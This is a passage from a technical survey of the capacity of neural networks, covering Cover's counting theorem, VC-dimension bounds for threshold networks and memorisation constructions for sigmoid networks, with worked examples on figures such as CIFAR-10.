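Cover's method of adding one point at a time proves the theorem with non-strict inequalities. Whether or not the points are in general position, adding a non-zero vector y increases the number of separable dichotomies by the number that are separable after the old points are projected along y. Any s − 1 of the projected vectors are still independent, and all the projected vectors together span r − 1 dimensions. If the limits hold for N vectors, the new number is therefore at least C(N, s) + C(N, s − 1) = C(N + 1, s) and at most C(N, r) + C(N, r − 1) = C(N + 1, r).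 To show that the inequalities are strict, Häberle and Bölcskei use a formula that Winder published in 1966 for the regions cut out by any set of hyperplanes.

Their second main result concerns points drawn from a set that may have a much lower dimension than the space around it, such as a curve, a curved surface or a union of planes. They define the set's capacity as the largest N for which at least half of the dichotomies are separable for almost every choice of N points from it. The feature vectors of each part of the set that has non-zero length, area or volume, whichever matches the set's own dimension, span some number of dimensions. The capacity is twice the smallest such number.

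A linear classifier in the plane has three weights, counting the bias, so its capacity is 6. If the data lie on a straight line, their feature vectors span only two dimensions and the capacity falls to 4. A direct count agrees: the label can change at most once along the line, which allows 8 of the 16 dichotomies of four points. If the data lie on a circle, the feature vectors of every arc span all three dimensions, and the capacity is 6, as it is for points spread over the whole plane. The line and the circle are both one-dimensional, but only the line lowers the capacity, because its feature vectors span fewer dimensions. A curve keeps Cover's capacity of two points per weight if each of its arcs spans every available dimension.

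Capacity falls most for sparse vectors. Suppose each data point has 1,000 coordinates, of which at most ten are non-zero. Such points lie on a union of ten-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of ten coordinates. The capacity of hyperplanes through the origin is then 20, compared with 2,000 for points in general position.

The figure of 20 is a guarantee for almost every choice of points, so it is set by the worst case, where all the points have their non-zero coordinates in the same ten positions. A sample spread over many subspaces has far more separable dichotomies, and if no two points share a non-zero coordinate, all the dichotomies are separable. Häberle and Bölcskei give exact counts for each way of distributing the points among the subspaces, and describe the capacity as a coarser summary of these counts. They note that in general neither this capacity nor the VC dimension bounds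 the other.

Thin data sets also change the result on ambiguous points. If all the training points and the new point come from the flattest component, the chance of ambiguity follows Cover's formula with that component's dimension in place of d. If the new point comes from a component that reaches outside the space spanned by the components of the training points, it is ambiguous with probability 1, however many training points there are. This happens with sparse data when a new point has a non-zero value in a coordinate that was zero in every training point. The training labels don't constrain the weight for that coordinate, so a large positive or negative weight can give the new point either label.

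## Networks of threshold units with hidden layers

Cover's theorem gives the exact number of dichotomies that one threshold unit can produce on points in general position. When a network has hidden layers and all its weights are adjustable, the number depends on where the points lie, even if they are in general position. Applying Cover's formula to each unit in turn still gives an upper bound that holds for every set of points.

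### Multiplying the counts

Let N input points be fixed, and let a network have k threshold units, including the output unit. The units are numbered so that each receives only the network's inputs and the outputs of lower-numbered units. Unit i has Wᵢ weights, including its bias, and the network has W = W₁ + … + Wₖ weights in total.

The first unit is an ordinary threshold unit. Across the N points it can output at most C(N, W₁) different lists of N bits. Choose one of these lists. The inputs of the second unit are now known at all N points, so it can output at most C(N, W₂) lists. Some of its input vectors may coincide or lie in special positions, but that can only lower the count. Continuing in this way to the output unit shows that the network can produce at most

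C(N, W₁) × C(N, W₂) × … × C(N, Wₖ)

dichotomies of the N points.

The argument depends on each unit passing binary outputs to the next. The weights of the first unit can vary continuously, but its outputs at N points form one of finitely many lists, so the second unit has only finitely many possible tables of inputs. A unit with real-valued output, such as a ReLU, can produce infinitely many tables, so the argument no longer has a finite number of tables to multiply by.

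A simpler form of the limit follows from two estimates. For N ≥ D, C(N, D) is at most binom(N, 0) + … + binom(N, D). Multiplying this sum by (D/N)^D gives at most the sum of the terms binom(N, i)(D/N)^i, which is at most (1 + D/N)^N and therefore at most e^D. Hence C(N, D) ≤ (eN/D)^D. The product of these estimates over all units is largest when every unit has the same number of weights, W/k, so the network can produce at most

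(ekN/W)^W

dichotomies. To shatter the points it must produce 2^N. At N = 2W log₂(ek), 2^N equals (ek)^(2W), while the limit is (2ek log₂(ek))^W. The first is larger whenever ek exceeds 2 log₂(ek), which is true for two or more units. The VC dimension is therefore below 2W log₂(ek).

Baum and Haussler published this bound in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), though Maass's *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (1994) credits a bound of order W log W to Cover's 1964 thesis. Baum and Haussler wanted to know how many training examples are enough for a good fit to carry over to new examples. They proved that if a network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of at least (32W/ε) ln(32k/ε) random training examples, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of future examples from the same source.

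For a network with 3,072 inputs, 17 hidden units and one output unit, W is 52,259. For an error rate of 10%, the bound requires about 145 million examples, while Widrow's rule of thumb, ten examples per weight, gives about 520,000. Baum and Haussler considered the bound's constant of 32 a large overestimate and the rule of thumb fairly accurate in practice. They also showed that a training method that deletes connections needs examples roughly in proportion to the connections it keeps, because the freedom to choose which ones to keep only enlarges the logarithmic factor.

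### Committee machines

The same multiplication limits how many randomly labelled points a network can fit. Its best-known application is to committee machines, which go back to Nils Nilsson's book *Learning Machines* (1965). A committee machine has one hidden layer of k threshold units, where k is usually odd, and outputs their majority vote. Only the hidden weights are adjustable. Each hidden unit receives all the inputs in the fully connected version and a separate share of them in the tree version.

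Since the output unit has nothing to adjust, the product runs over the k hidden units alone. Cover's separating capacity requires at least half of the 2^N dichotomies, so (ekN/W)^W must be at least 2^(N−1). Write α for N/W, the number of points per weight. Taking logarithms and dividing by W gives, for large W,

α ≤ log₂ k + log₂(eα)

The second term grows far more slowly than the first, so for large k the capacity per weight grows at most like log₂ k. *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (Mitchison and Durbin, 1989) gives this bound. It holds for any fixed Boolean function of the hidden units, because the derivation does not use the majority vote. With 1,000 hidden units, log₂ k is about 10 and the limit is about 15.3 points per weight.

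The exact growth rate of C(N, D) gives slightly better limits for small k. When D is a fraction p of N, with p at most one half, log₂ C(N, D) is close to N times the binary entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Each hidden unit has W/k weights, so p is 1/(αk), and the limit is the α at which kH(1/(αk)) = 1. For one unit, this gives Cover's value of 2.

For more than thirty years, these figures were the best proven upper bounds for small tree committees. *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* (Stojnic, 2023) lowered two of them for points with independent, normally distributed coordinates, in the limit of many inputs.

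| Hidden units | Limit from counting (points per weight) | Stojnic's limit for the tree version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.421 | 4.025 |
| 5 | 6.425 | 5.769 |

Stojnic's method improves on counting only up to five hidden units.

The counting argument includes every list of outputs that the hidden units could produce, whether or not the vote makes good use of them, so its upper limit may be far too high for a particular machine. Mitchison and Durbin computed small cases and found capacities above twice the number of inputs but well below their upper limit. In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, Monasson and Zecchina (1995) used statistical physics to calculate that the capacity of a tree committee with many hidden units grows only like √(ln k) points per weight. A parity machine, which multiplies the ±1 outputs of its hidden units instead of taking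 a vote, reaches log₂ k, so an upper bound that holds for all fixed output functions cannot grow more slowly than that.

The bound also rules out the √k growth that the simplest physics calculation gives for committee machines, as Xiong, Kwon and Oh note in *The Storage Capacity of a Fully-Connected Committee Machine*. Their refined calculation gives √(ln k) for the fully connected version too.

### Baum's slices

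The oldest construction fits any labelling of N distinct points with N − 1 hidden threshold units. Its hyperplanes are all perpendicular to a direction along which no two points have the same position, with one hyperplane in each gap between neighbours. Each point is then in its own slice, and the output weights can switch the label on or off at each gap. All N − 1 units are needed when the points lie on a line and their labels alternate, because the label changes N − 1 times and each hyperplane crosses the line at most once. The memorisation capacity of k hidden threshold units is therefore k + 1, however many inputs they have. Sontag proved that k sigmoid units have a capacity of at least 2k.

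General position allows a much smaller network. Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, showed that N/d hidden units, rounded up, can then produce every dichotomy of N points in d dimensions. The central idea is a thin slab:

1. Pick d points with the label +. Some hyperplane t = 0 passes through all of them, where t is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a bias, and by general position it contains no other point of the set.
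2. Let ε be smaller than the value of |t| at every other point. One hidden unit outputs 1 when t > −ε, and a second outputs 1 when t > ε.
3. Give the two units output weights +1 and −1. Together they contribute 1 inside the slab between their parallel hyperplanes and 0 everywhere else.
4. Repeat with the next d points labelled + until none are left. The output unit adds up the slabs and tests whether the sum exceeds one half.

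If most of the points are +, the slabs can isolate the − points instead, with the output reversed, so at most N/2 points need slabs.

For example, the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates each (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel). In a set of points of this size, the smaller class has at most 25,000 points, which fit in nine slabs of up to 3,072 points each, so 18 hidden units are enough.

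Baum's formula gives 17 units, fewer than before because one unit is used differently. Some hyperplane passes through exactly 3,072 of the points and has all the others on one side. Tilting it very slightly can put any chosen subset of those 3,072 points on the outer side without moving the hyperplane past any other point, so one unit can separate the two classes among them. At most 23,464 of the remaining 46,928 points belong to the smaller class. Eight slabs hold these points and use two units each, for a total of 1 + 16 = 17 units.

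This is the network with 52,259 weights from the earlier example, so the construction uses about one weight per point. Baum and Haussler's upper bound on the VC dimension of this network is about 587,000. The figure of 17 hidden units applies to points in general position and not to CIFAR-10 itself, because real images need not be in general position and could include duplicates with different labels, which no network can fit.

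Binary inputs also violate general position, but the construction usually still works. Baum and Haussler proved that k hidden units can shatter roughly kd/2 randomly chosen corners of a d-dimensional cube, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows. Their proof uses the fact that the space spanned by slightly fewer than d random corners almost never contains any other corner, apart from their negatives.

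Baum also used counting to put a lower bound on the number of weights any network needs, whatever its arrangement. A network that can produce every dichotomy of N points needs at least about N/log₂ N weights, or roughly 3,200 for 50,000 points. If each of its W weights can take only g values, the network has at most g^W settings, so it needs at least N/log₂ g weights. Baum concluded that using real-valued weights instead of weights with a few possible values reduces the number needed by only a logarithmic factor.

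### Why the count varies between point sets

Mitchison and Durbin pointed out that the number of dichotomies a multilayer network can produce varies between sets of points in general position, even with two hidden units and points in the plane. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, found that this number stays the same if the points move without ever leaving general position. The possible point sets therefore fall into finitely many regions. The count is constant within each region, and each region has a positive probability when the points are random.

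The count is exact in one of these regions, the one that contains the sets whose points lie on the curve (t, t², …, t^d). A hyperplane meets this curve where a polynomial of degree at most d is zero, so it crosses the curve at most d times, and the k hyperplanes of the first hidden layer cross it at most dk times. Between crossings no unit in that layer changes its output, so the network's output cannot change either, however many layers follow. The network can therefore produce only labellings that change at most dk times along the curve.

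One hidden layer is enough to produce all of these dichotomies. When d is even, the first hyperplane can cross the curve at the first d label changes, the second at the next d, and so on, with any spare crossings placed beyond the last point. If each unit is oriented to output 0 outside its own stretch of the curve, the sum of the outputs alternates between 0 and 1. Counting label changes, as in the derivation of Cover's formula for polynomials, gives C(N, dk + 1) dichotomies.

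With k units in the first hidden layer, the network can thus produce all dichotomies of N points on the curve when N is at most dk + 1, and at least half of them when N is at most 2(dk + 1). Kowalczyk defines capacity as the largest N for which the network produces half of the dichotomies with probability 1. Because the region around the curve has positive probability, this capacity lies between dk + 1 and 2(dk + 1). The longer account, *Estimates of Storage Capacity of Multilayer Perceptron with Threshold Logic Hidden Units* (1997), gives the same upper limit. Adding more hidden layers does not raise this limit.

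This is compatible with the parity machine storing log₂ k points per weight, because the two capacities are defined differently. Kowalczyk's capacity must hold for almost every point set, so the least favourable region of point sets determines it, even if that region is extremely unlikely. The physicists' storage capacity concerns typical random points in the limit of many inputs, so unlikely regions do not affect it.

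Kowalczyk also reports that k units can fit every dichotomy of any dk + 1 points in general position. The exact minimum for N points is therefore (N − 1)/d hidden units, rounded up. This differs from Baum's figure only when N is one more than a multiple of d. For example, three points in the plane need one unit, while Baum's figure is two. For the 50,000 points, both formulas give 17.

### Storing several labels in one weight

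Baum's construction shows that a network with one hidden layer and W weights can have a VC dimension of about W, while the upper bound is of order W log W. Baum and Haussler left open whether the logarithm was necessary. Maass proved that it was, using a network with two hidden layers. Many researchers had guessed otherwise, since a single unit's VC dimension equals its number of weights, and it is hard to see how a network's VC dimension could exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions.

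The network shatters a set of n² log₂ n points, where n is a power of two. Each point is a bit string with exactly three ones, at position p in a block of length n, position q in a second block of length n, and position m in a block of length log₂ n. For each pair (p, q), the labels of its log₂ n points form a binary word. The network has to find the word for (p, q) and output its mth bit.

Suppose first that for each q, the n values of p have n different words. Every possible word v then belongs to exactly one p, and the network stores that p as a weight w(v, q) on the qth input of the second block. Each weight is a whole number from 1 to n, so it holds log₂ n bits of information about the labels.

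The first hidden layer has two units for each word v. Fixed weights 1, 2, …, n on the first block give the sum p, and one unit outputs 1 if p ≥ w(v, q), the other if p ≤ w(v, q). Both output 1 if v is the right word, and exactly one does otherwise. To compute the mth bit, a unit in the second hidden layer adds the outputs of both units for each of the n/2 words whose mth bit is 1. The sum is n/2 + 1 if the right word is among them and n/2 if it is not, so a threshold of n/2 + 1 gives the bit.

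With arbitrary labels, several values of p may have the same word. Maass therefore writes the table of words as the bitwise "exclusive or" of two tables without repetitions, using one pair for the lower half of the values of p and another for the upper half. The finished network has at most 17n² connections, of which 8n² depend on the labels.

The VC dimension is then at least n² log₂ n, so Baum and Haussler's bound has the right order of growth. Because of the factor of 17, this construction has more points than connections only when n is above 131,072. Kowalczyk cites a result by Akito Sakurai that gives the logarithmic factor with a single hidden layer. The VC dimension of large networks therefore exceeds Kowalczyk's capacity, whereas that of a single unit is half of Cover's capacity.

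### What further layers add

Baum ended by asking whether a network with two hidden layers of √N units each could produce any dichotomy of N points that meet some suitable condition. Such a network has only about 2√N units, but it has N weights between the hidden layers, roughly one per point. A single hidden layer needs about N/d units for points in d dimensions, so the second layer would save units only when d is smaller than √N. For 50,000 points, the two layers would have about 224 units each. A single hidden layer needs only 17 units with 3,072 inputs, but 5,000 with ten inputs.

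Some condition on the points is unavoidable, because N collinear points with alternating labels need N − 1 units in the first hidden layer, regardless of the later layers. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, requires the points to lie on a unit sphere, separated by a minimum distance that shrinks slowly as the layers grow wider. Under this condition, a network of threshold units can fit any labels on N points if it has at least a constant times N log⁵ N connections, not counting those into the first two hidden layers.

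The proof uses random weights and high thresholds. In a layer of n such units, each outputs 1 for only a small fraction of inputs, so two different points rarely activate the same units and their output vectors are nearly perpendicular. A second layer of the same kind brings the vectors even closer to perpendicular. A weighted sum of these vectors can then recover the labels of somewhat fewer than n points, since each vector contributes strongly at its own point and adds only a little noise at the others. Several units in the next layer each handle one batch of the data, so the number of points the network can fit grows with the number of connections.

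Vershynin's theorem describes rates of growth, and its logarithmic factor, log⁵ N, is about 150,000 for 50,000 points (using natural logarithms). Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, reduced this factor to log² N and greatly weakened the dependence on the separation distance δ. Ignoring logarithms, their networks use 1/δ + √N units and d/δ + N weights, whereas Vershynin's number of units grows like e^(1/δ²) as δ shrinks. Their result also doesn't require the points to lie on a sphere.

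The first layer gives every point its own binary code. A random hyperplane through the origin passes between two points whose directions differ by an angle δ with probability δ/π. With enough random hyperplanes, the expected number of pairs that none of them separates falls below one, so some choice of hyperplanes separates every pair. For 50,000 points whose directions differ by at least 0.1 radians (about 6°), 648 hyperplanes are enough. Later layers shorten the codes to a length of order log N, then expand them so that batches of about √N codes become linearly independent, which lets one unit fit any labels on a batch.

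The binary codes also limit deep threshold networks, because two points with the same code after the first layer get the same label at the end. Rajput and colleagues prove that for some δ-separated data sets the first layer needs about 1/√δ units, up to logarithmic factors, however deep the network is. Neither their condition nor Baum's implies the other. Points in general position can be arbitrarily close together, which makes the first layer in their construction grow without limit. Separated points may all lie on one low-dimensional plane, where Baum's slabs fail.

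*On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same bottleneck for networks with many layers. Along any straight line through the input space, the output is constant except for at most p₁ jumps, where p₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. Depth and the width of later layers do not change this bound. When the input dimension d is low, this severely limits the VC dimension, which is at most of order p^d if every hidden layer has width p.

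In a threshold network with ten first-layer units and inputs in the plane, for example, the units' ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 cells. On N points, the first layer can produce at most C(N, 3)^10 tables of outputs, and the later layers can label the cells in at most 2^56 ways. The product is smaller than 2^N once N exceeds 210, so no such network shatters more than 210 points, however many layers it has.

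Depth does help in other ways. Two hidden layers can exactly represent any function that is constant on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. A single hidden layer of threshold units cannot always do this. For example, it cannot represent, on the whole square around the origin, the function that is 1 where exactly one of two coordinates is positive. But Kong and colleagues say it is unknown whether threshold networks gain anything from large depth.

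Skip connections, which feed the original inputs to some units in every hidden layer, get round the bottleneck. With them, a network of L layers of width p has VC dimension of order Lp², up to logarithmic factors. This is proportional to the number of weights, as in shallow networks. Adding s units per layer that pass on a weighted sum without a threshold raises the order to the larger of Lp² and L²ps. If s is proportional to p, the VC dimension grows with the square of the depth, while the number of weights grows only linearly with depth.

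## Networks of sigmoid units

A threshold unit outputs one bit for each point, while a sigmoid unit outputs a real number. Sigmoid networks can therefore fit many point sets with fewer units. Their capacity is also harder to bound, because Baum and Haussler's method of multiplying the counts for individual units works only when each unit has finitely many output values.

### Random hidden weights and a solvable system

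To fit arbitrary real targets y₁, …, y_N at N distinct points x₁, …, x_N, the simplest construction uses a hidden layer of N logistic units with random weights and biases. Let H be the N × N matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the output of unit i at x_j. With output weights v, the network's outputs at the N points are Hv, so fitting the targets means solving the linear system Hv = y, which has a solution for every y if H is invertible.

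For the points 0 and 1 on a line and two units that compute σ(x) and σ(2x), the rows of H are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.731, 0.881). Fitting the targets 0 and 1 requires output weights of −6.68 and 6.68.

H is invertible with probability 1, for the following reasons:

1. A random weight vector a gives the N points N different sums t_j = a·x_j. Two points get the same sum only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and the chance of that is zero.
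2. With a fixed, the outputs of one unit form the column (σ(t₁ + b), …, σ(t_N + b)), which traces a curve in N-dimensional space as the bias b varies. Suppose this curve stayed in a hyperplane through the origin. Then α₁σ(t₁ + b) + … + α_Nσ(t_N + b) would be zero for every b, with coefficients α that are not all zero. For negative t, the logistic function equals the series e^t − e^(2t) + e^(3t) − …. For very negative b, the sum is therefore a power series in e^b, and its mth coefficient is, up to sign, α₁z₁^m + … + α_N z_N^m, where z_j = e^(t_j). All these coefficients would have to be zero. The first N of them give N linear equations for the α's, and because the z_j are positive and all different, the only solution is α = 0. The curve therefore leaves every hyperplane through the origin.
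3. Now add the columns one at a time. Before the last column is in place, the earlier ones lie in some hyperplane through the origin. The next column falls into that hyperplane only for isolated values of b, which a random bias has no chance of hitting. Each new column is therefore independent of the earlier ones, and N of them make H invertible.

*Extreme learning machine* (Huang, Zhu and Siew, 2006) turned this argument into a training method that draws the hidden weights at random, never changes them, and finds the output weights by linear algebra. If there are fewer units than points, it minimizes the squared error. In Cover's terms, the random units are fixed features. Using one unit per point is wasteful because, for 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates, the network has about 154 million parameters and the method solves for only 50,000 of them.

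Huang and colleagues state their theorem for every infinitely differentiable activation function, which is too general. The function t² is a counterexample. For one-dimensional inputs, every unit that uses it computes a quadratic in x, so all columns of H lie in a three-dimensional space and H is not invertible for more than three points. Their proof derives infinitely many equations for N − 1 coefficients and takes this to be a contradiction, although the equations may be redundant. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, prove a sound version. If the activation function is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it around every point, and is not a polynomial, then H is invertible for almost all hidden weights and almost all sets of N points. Their version needs no biases, but without biases the restriction to almost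 all sets is necessary. A tanh unit without a bias has opposite outputs at x and −x, so if the data contain both, one row of H is the negative of another and H is not invertible.

### Which activation functions work on every set

Choosing the hidden weights by hand works for a much wider range of units. *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Huang and Huang, 1991) shows that N − 1 hidden units can fit any real values at N distinct points. Later papers, including work by Yun and colleagues and Madden's *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024), cite this as a result on sigmoids, but the hidden units in Huang and Huang's construction are threshold units.

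The construction starts with the point farthest from the origin. Some hyperplane separates this point from all the others, and the first hidden unit outputs 1 on the point's side and 0 on the other. The construction then removes that point, separates the farthest remaining point with a second hyperplane, and continues until one point remains. Unit i therefore outputs 1 at point i and 0 at every later point. With an extra column of ones for the output bias, the table of hidden-unit outputs is triangular with ones on its diagonal. Its determinant is 1, so the output weights can be solved for any targets. The same hidden units serve any number of outputs, each with its own output weights. The result also extends to logistic units. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a large enough factor brings its outputs at the N points arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the determinant stays close to 1.

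Guang-Bin Huang and Haroon Babri proved in 1998 that N hidden units can fit any values at N distinct points if the activation function g is nonlinear, bounded, and has a limit in at least one direction. A triangular table of unit outputs again shows why. Suppose g(t) tends to ℓ as t grows, and pick a t₀ where g(t₀) differs from ℓ. Order the points by their positions s₁ < … < s_N along some direction, and let unit i compute g(γ(s − s_i) + t₀). Its output at point i is g(t₀) for every γ. As γ grows, its output tends to ℓ at later points and stays bounded at earlier ones. The output bias can subtract ℓ from every entry, so the determinant tends to (g(t₀) − ℓ)^N, which is not zero. If g were unbounded, the entries for earlier points could grow fast enough to offset those that vanish. Threshold units, all sigmoids and bell-shaped functions meet the conditions. The sine fails because it has no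 limit, and the ReLU fails because it is unbounded.

### Two labels per unit

These constructions use about one unit per point. Sontag showed that sigmoids can handle twice as many points per unit. Each entry in the table is the largest N for which one layer of k hidden units can handle every set of N distinct points. A direct connection is a weight from an input straight to the output.

| Hidden units | Any labels | Any real values, to any accuracy |
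|---|---|---|
| Threshold | k + 1 | k + 1 |
| Threshold, with direct connections | 2k + 2 | k + 2 |
| Continuous sigmoid | at least 2k | at least 2k − 1 |
| Piecewise-linear sigmoid | 2k | 2k |

The number of input coordinates doesn't matter, because points on a line are the worst case. Along a line, k threshold units cut the output into k + 1 constant pieces. Direct connections add the same slope to every piece. If the output rises from negative to positive on each piece and drops back to negative at each jump, its sign changes once on each of the k + 1 pieces and once at each of the k jumps. These 2k + 1 changes are enough to fit 2k + 2 points with alternating labels. The shared slope helps much less with real-valued targets. If k + 3 points share k + 1 pieces, at least two pairs of neighbouring points each lie within a single piece, and one slope can't in general fit both pairs.

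A sigmoid unit can replace the direct connections because, with very small weights, it operates only around a point where its slope is not zero, and there it is almost linear. With very large weights, it is almost a threshold unit. One almost linear unit and k − 1 almost threshold units can therefore handle as many points as k − 1 threshold units with direct connections, which is 2(k − 1) + 2 = 2k.

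For the piecewise-linear sigmoid, which equals t between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, 2k is exact. Along a line, each unit has two corners, so k units give at most 2k + 1 straight pieces. All the units are constant on the two outermost pieces, so the output can cross zero on at most 2k − 1 pieces. The network therefore cannot produce an alternating labelling of 2k + 1 points on the line, which needs 2k crossings. Sontag conjectured that 2k is also close to the truth for the logistic function, but could prove only much higher upper bounds.

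The parity function depends only on how many inputs are 1, so computing it for n inputs amounts to labeling n + 1 points on a line alternately. Four sigmoid units can compute the parity of seven inputs, while the standard threshold construction uses seven units. Sontag also found an advantage for sigmoid units in the plane, where the VC dimension is at least 4k − 1 for k sigmoid units and at least 2k + 1 for k threshold units.

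### A second hidden layer

A second hidden layer reduces the number of sigmoid units much further, even for arbitrary sets of distinct points. Tamura and Tateishi first brought it down to N/2 + 3, with an error as small as one likes. Guang-Bin Huang then reached the order of √N in 2003, with a construction that Yun and colleagues describe. In outline:

1. Order the points along some direction and divide them into K consecutive groups of N/K points.
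2. Put N/K random sigmoid units in the first hidden layer. By the rank argument, their outputs on any one group form an invertible table. For each group, some weighted sum of these outputs therefore takes any desired values on that group.
3. Put one unit for each group in the second hidden layer, and feed it that group's weighted sum. The sum is right for points in the group and arbitrary for all others.
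4. Add two steep units per group to the first layer as filters, one that switches on for points before the group and one for points after it. Give both a large negative weight into the group's second-layer unit. For a point outside the group, they push that unit to its lower limit, which is 0 for a logistic unit.
5. Let the output add up the second-layer units, after scaling the targets to fit within the range of the sigmoid.

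The first layer has N/K + 2K units and the second has K. For 50,000 points and K = 125, the total is 650 + 125 = 775 units, compared with 25,003 for the construction of Tamura and Tateishi. The fit is approximate because the filtered units output values close to 0, not exactly 0. *Simplification of a specific two-hidden-layer feedforward networks* (Chen, Huang and Siew, 2003) merges each pair of filters into one unit with a special activation function. For one output, this lowers the total from 2√(3N) to 2√(2N), or about 632 units for 50,000 points.

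The saving comes from using the same 400 random units for all 125 groups, while the 81,250 weights between the layers hold the information about individual points. Threshold units can't do this on every set, because they give the same outputs for all points within one cell of the first layer, whereas sigmoid units still distinguish them.

### Fitting almost every set

Each hidden unit can fit many more points if we exclude special arrangements of them. Baum showed this for threshold units fitting labels. Madden and Thrampoulidis extended the result to smooth units and arbitrary real targets, showing that k hidden units, with k even, can exactly fit almost every set of up to kd/2 points in d dimensions.

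Their proof applies the rank argument to derivatives. Take two units with nearly equal weight vectors, a + εu and a, and give them output weights 1/ε and −1/ε. Together they contribute

[σ((a + εu)·x) − σ(a·x)]/ε ≈ σ′(a·x)(u·x)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The right-hand side is linear in the d coordinates of u, so a pair of units supplies d unknowns to solve for, while a single random unit supplies only its output weight. With k/2 pairs there are kd/2 unknowns, and each of the N points gives one linear equation. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that for almost all weights and points, these equations are solvable for every choice of targets once there are at least N unknowns. The approximation becomes exact through a standard theorem of calculus. For small ε, the true outputs are such a slight distortion of a linear map onto all possible targets that some u near the linear solution hits the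 targets exactly.

For 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates, the result shows that 34 units are enough. The matching limit is that k units can't fit arbitrary real targets if k(d + 2) is less than N, so at least 17 are necessary. The theorem covers sigmoids and even polynomials of high enough degree. For units that compute t^p, it requires binom(p + d − 1, d − 1) to be at least N. Squaring units (p = 2) meet this condition with 3,072 inputs, because the binomial is about 4.7 million. With ten inputs it is only 55, so the theorem would cover at most 55 points.

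The limit rests on Sard's theorem. For N fixed input points, a network maps its W parameters to N outputs. If this map is smooth and W is less than N, the possible outputs fill zero volume in N-dimensional space, just as a smooth curve has no area. Almost every list of N real targets is then impossible to fit exactly. Continuity alone would not be enough, because Peano's curve is continuous and fills a square. When the inputs are points on a line, each unit effectively has one input weight, one bias and one output weight, so k smooth units with an output bias have 3k + 1 parameters and can't fit arbitrary real values on more than 3k + 1 points.

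Sard's theorem does not limit how many labels a network can fit, because there are only 2^N ways to label N points with two classes, and a surface of zero volume can pass through or near all of them.

A natural question for deeper networks is whether each weight between hidden layers can also fit about one point. Masami Yamasaki claimed in 1993 that it can, up to a constant factor. For sigmoid networks with hidden layers of widths w₁, w₂, … and points in general position, the claim is that the network can fit real targets on N points if

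d⌈w₁/2⌉ + ⌊w₁/2⌋⌈w₂/2 − 1⌉ + ⌊w₂/2⌋⌈w₃/2 − 1⌉ + …

is at least N, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With ten inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, the sum is 10,900, about a quarter of the network's 42,601 parameters. Yun and colleagues point out that Yamasaki gave no full proof, and they could not find the extended manuscript. Madden describes the published argument as a sketch.

Madden has since proved a result of this kind for two or more hidden layers. It requires an activation function that is analytic around at least one point and not a polynomial there, so it covers tanh, arctan and the logistic function but not piecewise polynomials. For almost all data with one output, about 2√(2N) units are enough, or roughly 632 for 50,000 points. The lower limit from Sard's theorem is about half of that when there are few inputs. With ten inputs and two hidden layers, the network needs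 at least 308 units, counting the output. With 3,072 inputs the same formula gives only 19, because each first-layer unit then has thousands of weights. In networks with more than two hidden layers, the construction uses the earlier layers only to prepare the data and fits it with the last two. This leaves open Yamasaki's stronger claim, in which the weights between every pair of neighbouring layers count.

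### Smooth units with unlimited capacity

The definition of a sigmoid does not limit how many labels a sigmoid unit can fit. Sontag proved that, for some analytic sigmoids, a single hidden unit can produce every labelling of every finite set of points. He added that such functions are too complicated for any reasonable implementation.

Two units are enough to show the effect with an explicit formula. Consider

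σ(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t)/π + cos(t)/(10(1 + t²))

This function rises steadily from 0 to 1 and never differs from a plain arctan sigmoid by more than 0.1. If we add the outputs of two such units, with inputs t and −t, and subtract 1, the arctan terms cancel and leave cos(t)/(5(1 + t²)), which has the same sign as cos(t). Setting t = γx − π/2 gives the sign of sin(γx), so two units of this kind can produce every labelling that a sine unit can.

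At the points 1, 2, 4, 8, …, the sine produces every labelling. To find the frequency γ for a given labelling, we write 0 for each + and 1 for each −, append a final 1, read the result as a binary fraction z, and set γ = 2πz. For the labels +, −, −, +, the fraction is 0.01101 in binary, or 13/32, and γ is 146.25°. The angles γx at the four points are 146.25°, 292.5°, 585° and 1,170°. The last two are equivalent to 225° and 90°, so the signs of the sine are +, −, −, +. Each doubling of x moves the binary point one place to the right, and the digit just after the point decides the sign. One weight with enough digits can therefore encode any number of labels, so the two-unit network, like the sine unit, has infinite VC dimension.

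Sard's theorem still applies. The outputs of sin(γx) at two or more points trace a curve, which misses almost every list of real values.

### What replaces counting for the logistic function

The logistic function has no such oscillation, and Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1993 that networks of logistic units have finite VC dimension. Their proof uses a result from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets a given language of formulas can describe. By that result, any set of real numbers definable using addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function consists of finitely many points and intervals. This fails if the sine function is also allowed, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The proof gives no useful estimate of the size of the VC dimension.

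Karpinski and Macintyre, in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, gave the first bound on the VC dimension of sigmoid networks that is polynomial in the number of weights. Their method generalises the weight-space version of Cover's count. Each of the N points again defines a surface, the set of parameter settings at which the network's output for that point is zero, and the number of regions between the surfaces limits the number of dichotomies. For sigmoid networks the surfaces are curved instead of flat, and two of them may meet in many separate pieces. In the extreme case of a sine unit sin(γx) with one parameter γ, a single point x gives a zero at every multiple of π/x, and these zeros divide the line of possible γ values into infinitely many regions.

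The proof therefore has to bound the number of pieces:

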